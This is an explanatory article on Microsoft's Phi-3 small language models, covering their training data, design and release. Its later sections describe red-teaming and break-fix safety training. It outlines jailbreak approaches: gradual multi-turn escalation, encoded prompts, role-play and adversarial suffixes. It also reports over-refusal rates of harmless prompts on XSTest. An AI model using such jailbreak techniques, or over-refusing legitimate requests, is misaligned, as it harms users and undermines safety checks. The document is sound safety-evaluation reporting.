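# Phi-3: Microsoft's small language models of 2024 and their "break-fix" safety training

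## The Phi-3 models: sizes, training data and release

Phi-3 is a family of small language models that Microsoft released in April and May 2024. Its four main models have 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. Three handle only text, and the fourth also takes images. Anyone may download and modify them and run them on their own hardware. Microsoft trained them on heavily filtered web pages and on text that larger language models wrote for the purpose. It reported that even the smallest scored close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Microsoft then did safety training in repeated rounds, testing the models with attacks and fixing the failures it found.

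A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in that computation, which *Tiny but mighty*, a Microsoft feature article from the launch, calls "algorithmic knobs". A "small" language model has few enough parameters to run cheaply or on a personal device.

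During pre-training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training trains the model to answer and also shapes what it refuses. Phi-3's post-training had two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is further training on example prompts with good answers. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

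A model's weights are roughly the same as its parameters, and a model has open weights if people can download them. Microsoft published the Phi-3 weights but kept the training text private, so outsiders can test what the models do but cannot look up what text they were trained on.

### Choosing and writing the training text

Until about 2023, the usual way to improve a language model was to use more parameters, more text and more computing power. Researchers had found fairly regular curves, the "scaling laws", that relate those quantities to how well a model predicts, assuming the kind of text stays the same. Microsoft's Phi researchers asked what would happen if it changed.

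The work behind the Phi-3 models began with children's stories. Ronen Eldan, a Microsoft researcher, was reading to his daughter when he wondered how much a model could learn from words a four-year-old knows. According to Microsoft, the researchers made a list of 3,000 words and had a large language model write millions of stories, each using one noun, one verb and one adjective from the list. They then trained very small models, of around 10 million parameters, on the resulting dataset, TinyStories. These models wrote fluent, grammatical stories, which surprised the researchers.

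Phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for Python code, came out in June 2023 and used a more elaborate version of the same method. The team collected public material and filtered it for educational value. It then used this material to prompt a large model to write new text, filtered the output, and repeated the process with the text that remained. After several weeks, the team had a corpus it named CodeTextbook. Phi-1.5 extended the approach to reasoning. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, followed in December 2023. Microsoft wrote in the Phi-3 launch post that Phi-2 had outperformed models up to 25 times its size in language comprehension.

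Phi-3 was trained on a scaled-up version of the phi-2 dataset. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) states that "the innovation lies entirely in our dataset for training."

1. Take publicly available web pages and filter them hard by "educational level". The researchers do not define the term much further, but Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work, spoke of documents that explain things very well. A person can recognise such a page easily enough. Nobody can do it for more than a terabyte of text, so language models helped with the sorting.
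2. Have large language models write additional text in the manner of a textbook, on mathematics, coding, common-sense reasoning and general knowledge of the world. This is the synthetic data. The team checked and filtered it too, and threw some of it away.
3. Pre-train in two phases, one after the other. Phase one consists mostly of web pages and supplies general knowledge and a grasp of language. Phase two combines a still more heavily filtered subset of those same pages with synthetic text aimed at logical reasoning and various niche skills.

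The filter removes some sound text as well as junk, because the researchers wanted the text best suited to a model of a given size, which they call the "data optimal" regime. Their example is the score of a Premier League match on a particular day, which might be good training data for a very large model. In a model of 3.8 billion parameters, it takes up capacity that the researchers would rather use for "reasoning", so they filter it out.

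The researchers say in a footnote that they use "optimal" in an aspirational sense and have not found a provably best data mixture for any model size. They give no formula for how much text about football, for example, to include in the training data for a model of a given size. They have a general direction and use a good deal of judgment to decide which pages fit it.

Microsoft warned at launch that Phi-3 models do worse on tests of factual knowledge, such as the trivia questions in TriviaQA, and attributed this to their limited capacity to retain facts. Deliberately removing facts from the training data presumably contributes too. The researchers suggested connecting the model to a search engine so that it can look up facts it hasn't stored.

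It is harder to tell how much of the models' quality comes from the choice of text than that line about innovation suggests, because Phi-3-mini was also trained on a great deal of text. It saw 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 870 per parameter, while Meta had trained its much larger Llama 2 models on 2 trillion. A well-known 2022 rule of thumb from DeepMind, for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget, was about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a small model for far longer than that makes sense if many people are going to run it, and it improves the model whatever text is used. Separating the effect of the text from that of longer training would require training the same model for equally long on ordinary web text. The researchers instead plotted their models against the Llama 2 family, which differs from Phi-3 in more than its data.

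### The four models

The context length in the table is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can process at once. Each text model came in a short-context and a long-context version.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Context length | Main design differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 4K or 128K | Block structure similar to Llama 2, same tokenizer; 32 layers |
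| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 4.8 trillion | 8K or 128K | Different tokenizer with a larger vocabulary; memory-saving attention; 10% extra multilingual data; 32 layers |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 4K or 128K | Phi-3-mini's design made larger; 40 layers |
| Phi-3-vision | 4.2 billion | 0.5 trillion (text and images), on top of phi-3-mini's training | 128K | Image encoder joined to phi-3-mini |

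Microsoft deliberately gave phi-3-mini a structure similar to Llama 2's and the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Many developers already had software for Meta's model, and these similarities let them adapt that software directly to phi-3-mini.

Phi-3-small differs from the other models in its tokenizer, which handles languages other than English better, and in its attention mechanism. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens while processing the current one, but the model has to keep a record of every earlier token in memory, and this record gets large when the text is long. Phi-3-small shrinks it in two ways. Groups of four attention "queries" share a single "key", so there is less to store. In some layers, each part of the attention mechanism covers only certain blocks of the earlier text, with different parts covering different blocks so that together they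 cover all of it.

The researchers trained phi-3-medium partly to see whether their data would also suit a larger model. They report that some benchmarks improved much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion, "perhaps indicating" that the data mixture needed more work for a model of that size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score rose six percentage points from 3.8 to 7 billion parameters and three from 7 to 14 billion.

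This fits the data-optimal idea fairly well. If the filter removes football results to save a small model's capacity, a model with four times the capacity may be missing text it could have used. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because going from mini to small also changed the tokenizer, the attention and the amount of training text, any of which could have raised scores in the first step. Gains also tend to shrink as scores rise, so the paper's "perhaps" seems about right.

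Phi-3-vision takes a picture and a written prompt and produces text. The 23 May 2024 version of the report describes this original model, while later versions describe its successor, Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3-vision uses an image encoder built on CLIP, an existing vision model, to convert the picture into visual tokens. The long-context version of phi-3-mini then processes these together with the prompt's tokens and generates the answer. To handle large or oddly shaped pictures, the system cuts them into blocks and encodes each block separately.

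Phi-3-vision's training material included documents that mix text and images, captioned pictures, scanned PDF files, charts and tables. Microsoft trained the model to predict only the text, not the image tokens. On the web page for the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, Microsoft Research credits the model's results mainly to the strength of the language model inside it. According to Microsoft's model card, *Phi-3-vision-128k-instruct* (2024), training took only a day and a half on 512 Nvidia H100 chips. The card also lists limits: the model accepts one image per conversation, and Microsoft intended it for use in English.

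### Running phi-3-mini on a phone

The subtitle of the technical report promises a capable model "locally on your phone", and the arithmetic behind this is short. Microsoft trained phi-3-mini with 16 bits for each parameter. At that precision 3.8 billion parameters take up 7.6 billion bytes, more than the 6 GB of memory in an iPhone 14. The remedy is quantization, which means rounding every parameter to one of a small number of values. With 4 bits there are 16 values to choose from, and the sum becomes

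3.8 billion × 4 bits = 15.2 billion bits = 1.9 billion bytes.

The report's figure of "about 1.8 GB" is the same quantity in binary gigabytes, a unit of 1.07 billion bytes that programmers often use. Rounding a model's weights in this way usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

The researchers ran the 4-bit model offline on an iPhone 14. It produced more than 12 tokens a second, or around nine words, which is faster than most people read. At the same precision, phi-3-small would need about 3.5 GB and phi-3-medium 7 GB, so only the smallest of the three text models fit comfortably on a phone of that year.

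### Release, licence and successors

The report went online on 22 April 2024, and Microsoft released phi-3-mini the next day. On 21 May, at its Build developer conference, Microsoft (2024) introduced phi-3-vision and made phi-3-small and phi-3-medium available on Azure, its cloud service. All four models have the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use, as long as copies keep the copyright notice.

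From the first day, developers could download phi-3-mini from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, run it on a laptop with the program Ollama, or get it from Nvidia as a ready-made package for Nvidia's chips. They could also use it through Azure. According to Microsoft's deployment guide, Azure customers could either pay per use for a copy that Microsoft hosted or rent Azure machines and host the model themselves.

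Microsoft named ITC, an Indian conglomerate with an app for farmers called Krishi Mitra, as an example of a customer. The two companies were building an assistant for the app, and ITC's Saif Naik said they would use fine-tuned versions of Phi-3, with the goal of keeping a large model's accuracy at lower cost. The app reached over a million farmers, but Microsoft did not say how many had used the Phi-3 part.

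Microsoft released Phi-3.5 in August 2024 and Phi-4 that December. It was still extending the line in March 2026, when it added Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B to its Azure catalogue, a model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, depending on the prompt. A different family is now replacing Phi on personal devices. Al-Joundi (2026) announced in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* that the 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct would replace Phi Silica, the Phi model built into Windows, with general release planned for late January 2027. Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that Aion Instruct had replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser.

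Azure has largely dropped Phi-3. Microsoft's list of retired models gives 30 August 2025 as the retirement date for Phi-3 mini, small and medium, and directs customers to Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini. GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, withdrew the same models from its own model service that September. The replacements are also being withdrawn. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* lists five Phi-4 models as leaving Azure's catalogue on 17 January 2027, with a self-hosted Phi-4 as the suggested substitute.

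It is less clear whether customers can still host Phi-3 on rented Azure machines. Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini instruct (4k)* page was still in the catalogue in mid-2026, and Microsoft's May 2026 list of coming retirements for self-hosted models included no Phi-3 model. This hardly matters to people with their own hardware. Microsoft's *Phi-3-vision-128k-instruct* page was still up on Hugging Face in mid-2026, and the MIT licence lets anyone who has already downloaded the weights keep using and sharing them.

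## How the break-fix safety cycle worked

A pre-trained model has little tendency to refuse anything. If a prompt reads like the opening of a scam email, the model will most likely continue the email. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, published in July 2024, three months after phi-3-mini, describes how the company trained the models to refuse. In its "break-fix" cycle, a red team looks for prompts that produce harmful responses, a training team further trains the model to fix these failures, and the red team tests it again.

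| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety dataset curation | Public safety datasets and, after the first round, the weaknesses from the round before | Training examples |
| Safety post-training | Those examples, mixed with ordinary post-training data | Several trained versions of the model |
| Evaluation | The trained versions | Release candidates, chosen for safety and general quality |
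| Red teaming | The release candidates | A record of attacks that produced harmful answers |
| Vulnerability identification | Evaluation results and the red team's record | A list of weaknesses, which goes back to dataset curation |

The break-fix cycle contained a smaller loop between post-training and evaluation. The training team made several versions of the model on different mixtures of data, tested each saved copy, shortlisted the promising ones and went back to training, all before the red team saw a candidate. Automated tests require much less work than weeks of human review, so it makes sense to discard the weak versions first. But some versions will score well by luck, so a benchmark used to choose a model will slightly overstate that model's performance.

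The team tracked general quality alongside safety. It had to, because a model that refuses every request would pass any test for harmful content.

### The safety data

For part of the data, Microsoft started from two public sets of preference data, which contain prompts with several answers that people have compared. Anthropic collected one in 2022 to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, built the other from nearly 17,000 provocative prompts covering 14 categories of harm. Their crowdworkers ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which gave about 360,000 comparisons of each kind. The two rankings can conflict. A clear, accurate recipe for an illegal drug, for example, is helpful to the person who asked for it but very harmful.

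The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, an early assistant model with weak safety training, and crowdworkers labelled more than half of them unsafe. Even the better of two Alpaca answers may be a poor example to imitate. Microsoft had GPT-4 write new answers for its public data. These had no human rankings, and Microsoft doesn't explain how it paired them with the old answers.

It also rewrote questions as instructions, a method from Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues' *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They had fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples. A model whose safety examples were harmful questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than one whose safety examples were instructions. So a model may learn to refuse a question about how to commit a crime but still write a guide to it when told to.

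Bianchi and colleagues also found that training on just 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it was over-cautious on more than half of a set of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. A team that responds to every red-team finding by adding more refusals to the training data can therefore make its model worse.

Microsoft wrote the rest of its safety data in-house to address specific failures that the red team had reported. It used each of these datasets in either supervised fine-tuning or preference training, depending on where the data worked better. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, phi-3-small and phi-3-medium went through the same red-teaming process as phi-3-mini, with the same datasets and slightly more samples.

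### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

In the safety examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the good answer is often a refusal. SFT raises the probability of each token in that answer but includes no bad answers marked as bad.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. It grew out of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior.

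Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Write P(answer) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀(answer) for the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The best possible result of RLHF, for any given reward, satisfies

reward = β × log( P(answer) / P₀(answer) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

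The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The usual assumption about human preferences is that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two copies of the language model can supply, and it leads to a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

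loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(preferred) / P₀(preferred) ) − log( P(rejected) / P₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a user asks for an email that would trick an office worker into giving up a password. The preferred answer is a refusal that offers to explain how to recognise such emails, and the rejected answer is the email itself. At the start, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is about 0.69. If training then makes the refusal ten times as likely as it was and the email a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49 with β at 0.1, and further training can still lower it substantially. With β at 1, the same shift would lower the loss to 0.01, and training on this pair would nearly stop there, so a large β keeps the model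 close to its starting point.

The formula also gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Microsoft used the models' unwanted outputs as rejected answers, so those the red team elicited could go more or less straight into training. The launch post, *Introducing Phi-3*, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) among the safety measures, while both technical papers describe direct preference optimization (DPO). This is probably just loose wording, since DPO pursues the same mathematical objective. But DPO involves no reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 wrote some of the answers, so "human feedback" is not quite accurate either.

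### How the red team attacked

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group, worked independently of the people who trained Phi-3. It chose its categories of harm in line with Microsoft's company-wide Responsible AI Standard, so they didn't necessarily match the ones in the training data. That makes the testing more informative, because a model can do well on the kinds of harm it was trained to avoid and still fail on others. Both teams were part of Microsoft, though, and they wrote the safety paper together.

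The red team imagined two kinds of user. A "low-skilled adversary" is a typical chatbot user who simply asks for harmful content. An "intermediate adversary" tries to get around the model's safety training, for instance with prompts written for that purpose, called jailbreaks. The red team played each role in both single messages and longer conversations, which made four scenarios.

| | Single message | Conversation of several turns |
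|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled adversary | Direct requests in English | Repeated requests, with GPT-4 playing the user |
| Intermediate adversary | The same requests in common text encodings or inside publicly known jailbreaks | Gradual approaches to a harmful request, by hand |

Microsoft based these attacker profiles on the most common ways users might get harmful content out of a model. The profiles leave out expert attackers and anyone who downloads the weights and retrains the model to stop refusing. Such retraining is a real possibility for an open-weight model, and prompting can't test for it.

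The red team did much of the work with PyRIT, its own open-source toolkit. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report in *PyRIT* that the team spent six weeks preparing datasets and testing candidate text and vision models. The team started with hundreds of prompts and prompt-image pairs. PyRIT generated variations of these, for a total of over a thousand prompts across 15 categories of harm, including weapons, phishing, election information and hate speech. It sent the prompts to the models in bulk and stored the replies. A language model then scored each reply using instructions written for that category. The team ran the same tests on other companies' open models to see how Phi-3 compared.

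For the automated conversations, one model played the attacker, and another checked after every turn whether the attack had succeeded.

People checked the automatic scores and corrected them where necessary, although Microsoft doesn't report how often that was. They also ran the gradual approaches by hand and considered questions that are hard for a scoring model to judge, such as whether a conversation might make someone uncomfortable or whether users would trust bad advice. When Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT that February, it said that in a test of one of its Copilot assistants, the team had generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft also warned that automation does not replace manual probing, which is often how teams find blind spots.

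### One flaw, one round

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a release candidate refuses a direct request for a password-stealing email. A red teamer starts with harmless questions about office correspondence, gradually moves towards the real request, and gets the email by the sixth message. Because language models can answer the same input differently, she repeats the conversation 20 times. It works seven times. PyRIT's scorer flags six of these successes, and she corrects the one it missed.

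Next, people have to decide what the flaw is. "Writes scam emails" would be too narrow, because the tester finds that the same approach also produces fake invoices. They describe the weakness as the model's failure to detect where a conversation is heading, at least when the subject is fraud.

The training team writes a few hundred conversations of this kind that end in a refusal. It also builds DPO pairs with the candidate's own scam emails as the rejected answers. Then it trains three versions of the model with different amounts of the new data. The version with the least still writes scam emails when tricked. The version with the most refuses, but the quality tests show that it also refuses to help with an ordinary invoice. The version in between does well enough on both counts, so it becomes the new release candidate.

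When the red team tests the model again, the gradual approach now works once in 20 tries. But the red teamer gets the same email by disguising the request differently, and that disguise goes on the list for the next round.

### Why repeat it, and when to stop

Microsoft repeated the cycle because users will put a model in far more situations than one fine-tuning job can prepare it for. It reports that the cycle dealt with many more risks than a single job typically can. This is plausible because an attacker who succeeds with the easiest method has little reason to try another until someone blocks it, and new training data can introduce new faults.

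Microsoft compared the models before and after several rounds, and harmful answers to the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average. This supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. To do that, Microsoft would also have had to train a model once on all the data that the rounds eventually produced, and it reports no such test. The case for at least a second round doesn't really depend on that test, though, because much of the later data could not exist until the red team had attacked an earlier model.

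Microsoft says only that there were "multiple" or "several" rounds. It does not report the sizes of the safety datasets, their share of the training mixture, or the results of individual rounds. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the last round still turned up serious problems or hardly any, and they could copy the procedure only in outline.

The cycle has no stated stopping rule. Lopez Munoz and colleagues, red team members who wrote about the Phi-3 work that October, describe companies repeating such a cycle "as necessary", which leaves the decision to judgment. The safety paper calls alignment a "challenging and open-ended task", and it is hard to see how such a cycle could establish that no flaws remain, because a round in which the red team finds nothing may only mean that it tried the wrong things. In practice, the cycle ends for each version of a model when Microsoft releases it.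 People keep inventing attacks after that, and although Microsoft can train and publish a corrected version, it cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

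## What the safety tests measured and found

Microsoft reports that harmful answers to the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average, and charts the percentages for several categories of harm. It warns that these percentages are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. An ordinary user would see far fewer harmful answers. The reduction is therefore more informative than the rates, although a 75% fall could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

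The "before" models in this comparison seem to have had no safety training, since Microsoft also describes them as models without safety alignment. If so, the 75% figure reflects all of Microsoft's safety work, including the training on public datasets, and not just the fixes for what the red team found.

Microsoft doesn't say whether it kept the test prompts out of the training data. Some of that data targeted problems the red team had found, so the models may have been trained on these attacks or close variants. The improvement against new attacks could therefore be smaller than 75%. Microsoft could have settled this by keeping some of the red team's prompts out of training from the start.

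Microsoft published no numbers from the red team's comparison of Phi-3 with Google's Gemma 7B, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B.

### GPT-4 as attacker and judge

Microsoft published results for rival models on its own automated test, in which GPT-4 plays a user who wants something harmful and talks to the model for several turns. GPT-4 may ask repeatedly, or say that it needs the material "for a research purpose". It also grades the answers.

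In four of the five scenarios, GPT-4 asks the model for protected text such as song lyrics, asks it to continue harmful text, asks it to summarise harmful text, or tries to persuade it to ignore its safety training. The fifth checks whether the model sticks to the information in the prompt, which is a test of accuracy more than of harm.

In the first four, GPT-4 rates the severity of each answer from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). The defect rate is the share of answers at or above a chosen threshold. Suppose ten answers score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5. With a threshold of 1 the defect rate is 40%, and with a threshold of 3 it is 10%. Microsoft used different thresholds for different scenarios, so models can be compared only within a row of this table. Lower numbers are better in every row.

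| Scenario | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected text (threshold 1) | 24.0% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 56.2% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Continuing harmful text (threshold 3) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Summarising harmful text (threshold 3) | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Jailbreaks (threshold 1) | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 15.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
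| Straying from the prompt (score, 0 to 4) | 0.603 | 0.299 | 0.213 | 0.935 | 0.679 | 0.328 |

Microsoft concludes that its models did better than the others, or about as well, in all five scenarios. They clearly led on protected text, but Llama 3 did best at summarising harmful text, and Gemma did slightly better than phi-3-mini against jailbreaks. Microsoft gives neither the number of conversations nor margins of error, so differences of about a point may well be chance. A bigger model wasn't reliably safer. Phi-3-medium has nearly four times as many parameters as phi-3-mini, but its defect rate was higher in three of the four harm scenarios.

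Microsoft also tested Phi-2, which it had released without safety post-training. Phi-2 continued harmful text in 2.9% of cases, about four times phi-3-mini's rate. The two models were closer on jailbreaks, where Phi-2's defect rate was 15.0% and phi-3-mini's was 12.3%, and both had a rate of 24.0% for protected text. The comparison is rough because Phi-2 is a weaker model and may sometimes have failed to produce a usable harmful answer. Still, a reader who knew only the 75% figure would probably expect a larger gap.

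GPT-4 had also written some of the training answers. If GPT-4 tends to overlook some kind of harm, Phi-3 could learn to overlook it too, and the test would miss the problem. The red team's manual attacks are a partial check on this.

### XSTest and over-refusal

To test for over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests, Microsoft used XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The safe prompts tend to sound dangerous. One asks how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program, while its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a neighbour. Microsoft reports the results as rates, which convert to these counts:

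| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, of 200 (higher is better) | Safe prompts refused, of 250 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Phi-2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 191 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 163 | 6 |

Phi-3-small refused the most unsafe prompts, but it also refused more than a quarter of the safe ones, which may have lost it votes in blind comparisons by users. Llama 3 refused 30 fewer unsafe prompts and 60 fewer safe ones. The better choice depends on the use. A company building a homework helper for children might choose phi-3-small, but a programmer would find its refusals of safe prompts frustrating.

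Llama 3 did better than both phi-3-mini and phi-3-medium on unsafe and safe prompts. Microsoft writes that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" phi-3-medium. That description is fair for the unsafe prompts, where the difference is five, but phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts as Llama 3. Phi-3-mini also did worse than Gemma on both kinds of prompt.

Microsoft explains the results as a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which models that refuse more harmful prompts often refuse more harmless ones too. The table shows this pattern, but largely because Phi-2 and Mistral refused almost nothing of either kind. The pattern is much weaker among the other five models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 21 open-weight models, none from the Phi family, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts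 and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, did both less than 1% of the time, so a model can apparently be safe without refusing so many harmless requests.

However, Llama 3's six refusals probably understate how often it refuses harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 11% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, another collection of requests that sound dangerous. The measured rate of over-refusal depends a good deal on which harmless prompts a tester chooses.

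XSTest results in Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) work out to 174 unsafe and 53 safe prompts refused by Phi-3.5-mini, and 187 unsafe and 52 safe prompts refused by Phi-4-mini. Both models refused many more of the unsafe prompts than phi-3-mini had, but they still refused about a fifth of the safe ones.

### DecodingTrust and ToxiGen

Two other public benchmarks mainly test whether a model recognises harmful content, not whether it avoids producing it. A model may correctly label a sentence as hate speech and then write a similar one on request.

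ToxiGen contains 274,000 machine-written prompts, including hate speech that is often implicit and uses no slurs. Microsoft reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, phi-3-mini scored 0.764, phi-3-small 0.827 and phi-3-medium 0.855, compared with 0.677 for Mistral and 0.572 for Gemma. Size seems to help here, as one might expect of a test of understanding.

DecodingTrust covers a broader range of risks, and Microsoft used seven of its measures, including privacy, fairness and the ability to identify stereotypes. No model scored best on all seven. Phi-3-small had the best privacy score, 0.993, meaning it rarely put personal information such as phone numbers in its answers. It also had the worst fairness score, 0.589 against Gemma's 0.950. The fairness measure tests whether a model answers consistently when only an attribute such as a person's gender changes. Microsoft left Llama 3, its strongest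 rival on XSTest, out of both sets of results.

### Other languages

The red team attacked the original Phi-3 models only in English, because Microsoft had not trained them on curated multilingual data. It later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger model that passes each token through two of 16 "expert" networks, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Fluent speakers tested the model by hand. They translated one set of prompts into all the languages, tried well-known jailbreaks on requests the model normally refused, and drew it into role-play over several turns.

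The model behaved similarly in all four languages. It usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, though it often refused in English when the user had written in another language. Role-play worked much better, and attackers used it to get sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language. They also tried scenarios specific to Dutch and Chinese culture, but the model produced similar material in English, so translation did not cause the weakness. Microsoft gives no success rates for these tests.

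On XSafety, an automated test with about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, Phi-3.5-MoE refused 88% of the Spanish prompts but only 66% of the Chinese ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of similar behaviour across languages, because a model can respond to a malicious prompt harmlessly without refusing it. Microsoft also found that the model continued harmful text at rates of 0.8% in Spanish and 0.7% in Chinese. Mistral-Nemo, the rival model in these tests, also refused less often in Chinese, so the prompts or the grading may account for some of the gap.

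The evidence for the smaller Phi-3.5-mini is less reassuring. Microsoft later used GPT-4o to attack the model, and according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, 4% of Phi-3.5-mini's answers in English were harmful, compared with 6% to 8.5% in seven other languages. Those languages all have plenty of training text. Microsoft did not test extensively in languages with less, and it acknowledges that safety training in English may carry over to them less well.

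### Images

Microsoft published scores for Phi-3.5-Vision with and without safety training, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is safer. GPT-4V was OpenAI's image-reading model at the time.

| Benchmark | Without safety training | With safety training | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard (public) | 4.66 | 9.10 | 8.90 |
| RTVLM (public) | 3.56 | 5.44 | 6.81 |
| Microsoft's internal test | 7.06 | 8.16 | 8.55 |

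The gain from safety training varied a lot between benchmarks. On VLGuard, training roughly doubled the score and put a 4.2-billion-parameter model ahead of GPT-4V. On RTVLM, the improvement was smaller and the model remained clearly behind GPT-4V. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* says that Microsoft built training data to cover the categories of harm it had identified in these benchmarks, which is one reason for caution about the results. It doesn't say that Microsoft trained on the test questions.

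The finished model still solved some captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and described scam images that contained disinformation. Microsoft attributes these failures partly to useful skills the model learned in ordinary training. Reading distorted letters in a captcha is similar to reading a bad scan, so it is hard to train a model to do one and refuse the other.

### Later tests by Microsoft and MLCommons

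Microsoft's red team later spent two weeks attacking Phi-4 and found that it behaved much like the Phi-3 models. The team also found several new problems, which Microsoft addressed with further rounds of safety training. Phi-4 held up well against jailbreaks, encoded prompts and attacks over several turns.

On the internal test, Phi-4 had a defect rate of 7.3% for jailbreaks and 12.1% for protected text, both well below the Phi-3 models' rates. But it continued harmful text in 3.6% of cases, more than three times phi-3-medium's rate.

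The red team also tried adversarial suffixes, which it had left out of the two attacker profiles for Phi-3. These are strings of often meaningless text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, make a model more likely to comply. The algorithm that searches for them needs access to the model's weights, which anyone can get for an open-weight model. The suffixes that the team generated on phi-3-medium didn't work on Phi-4. This is mildly encouraging, but an attacker could run the same search on Phi-4 itself.

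MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association, has graded two Phi-3.5 models with its safety benchmark AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to defamation. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Phi-3.5-MoE as "Very Good" and Phi-3.5-mini as "Good", the same grade as GPT-4o. It does not include the original Phi-3 models.

These grades are relative to a reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and "Very Good" means fewer than half as many. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the reference comes from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. At least two small open models will therefore get "Good" or better, however safe or unsafe such models are in general. The automatic grader also makes enough mistakes that a model's margin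 of error can span several grades.

MLCommons got these English results by testing the two Phi-3.5 models through an online service, where a provider can add its own safety filters. Phi-3.5-mini's grade probably doesn't depend on such filters, because MLCommons also gave it a "Good" in French when testing the bare model. The benchmark's main limitation here is that it uses only single prompts. The red team's most successful attack on Phi-3.5-MoE was role-play over several turns, so that model's "Very Good" grade doesn't measure its best-known weakness.

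### Whether safety training lasts

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that fine-tuning after release can undo the safety training of open-weight models. The tests did not include any Phi models, but the finding matters for Phi-3 because Microsoft cannot control who fine-tunes downloaded copies.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. *MedRiskEval* (2025) includes XSTest results for MediPhi, a set of medical models built on a Phi model. The MediPhi models still refused nearly all the unsafe prompts, much as their base model did. But developers can't assume this result, so they have to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning.

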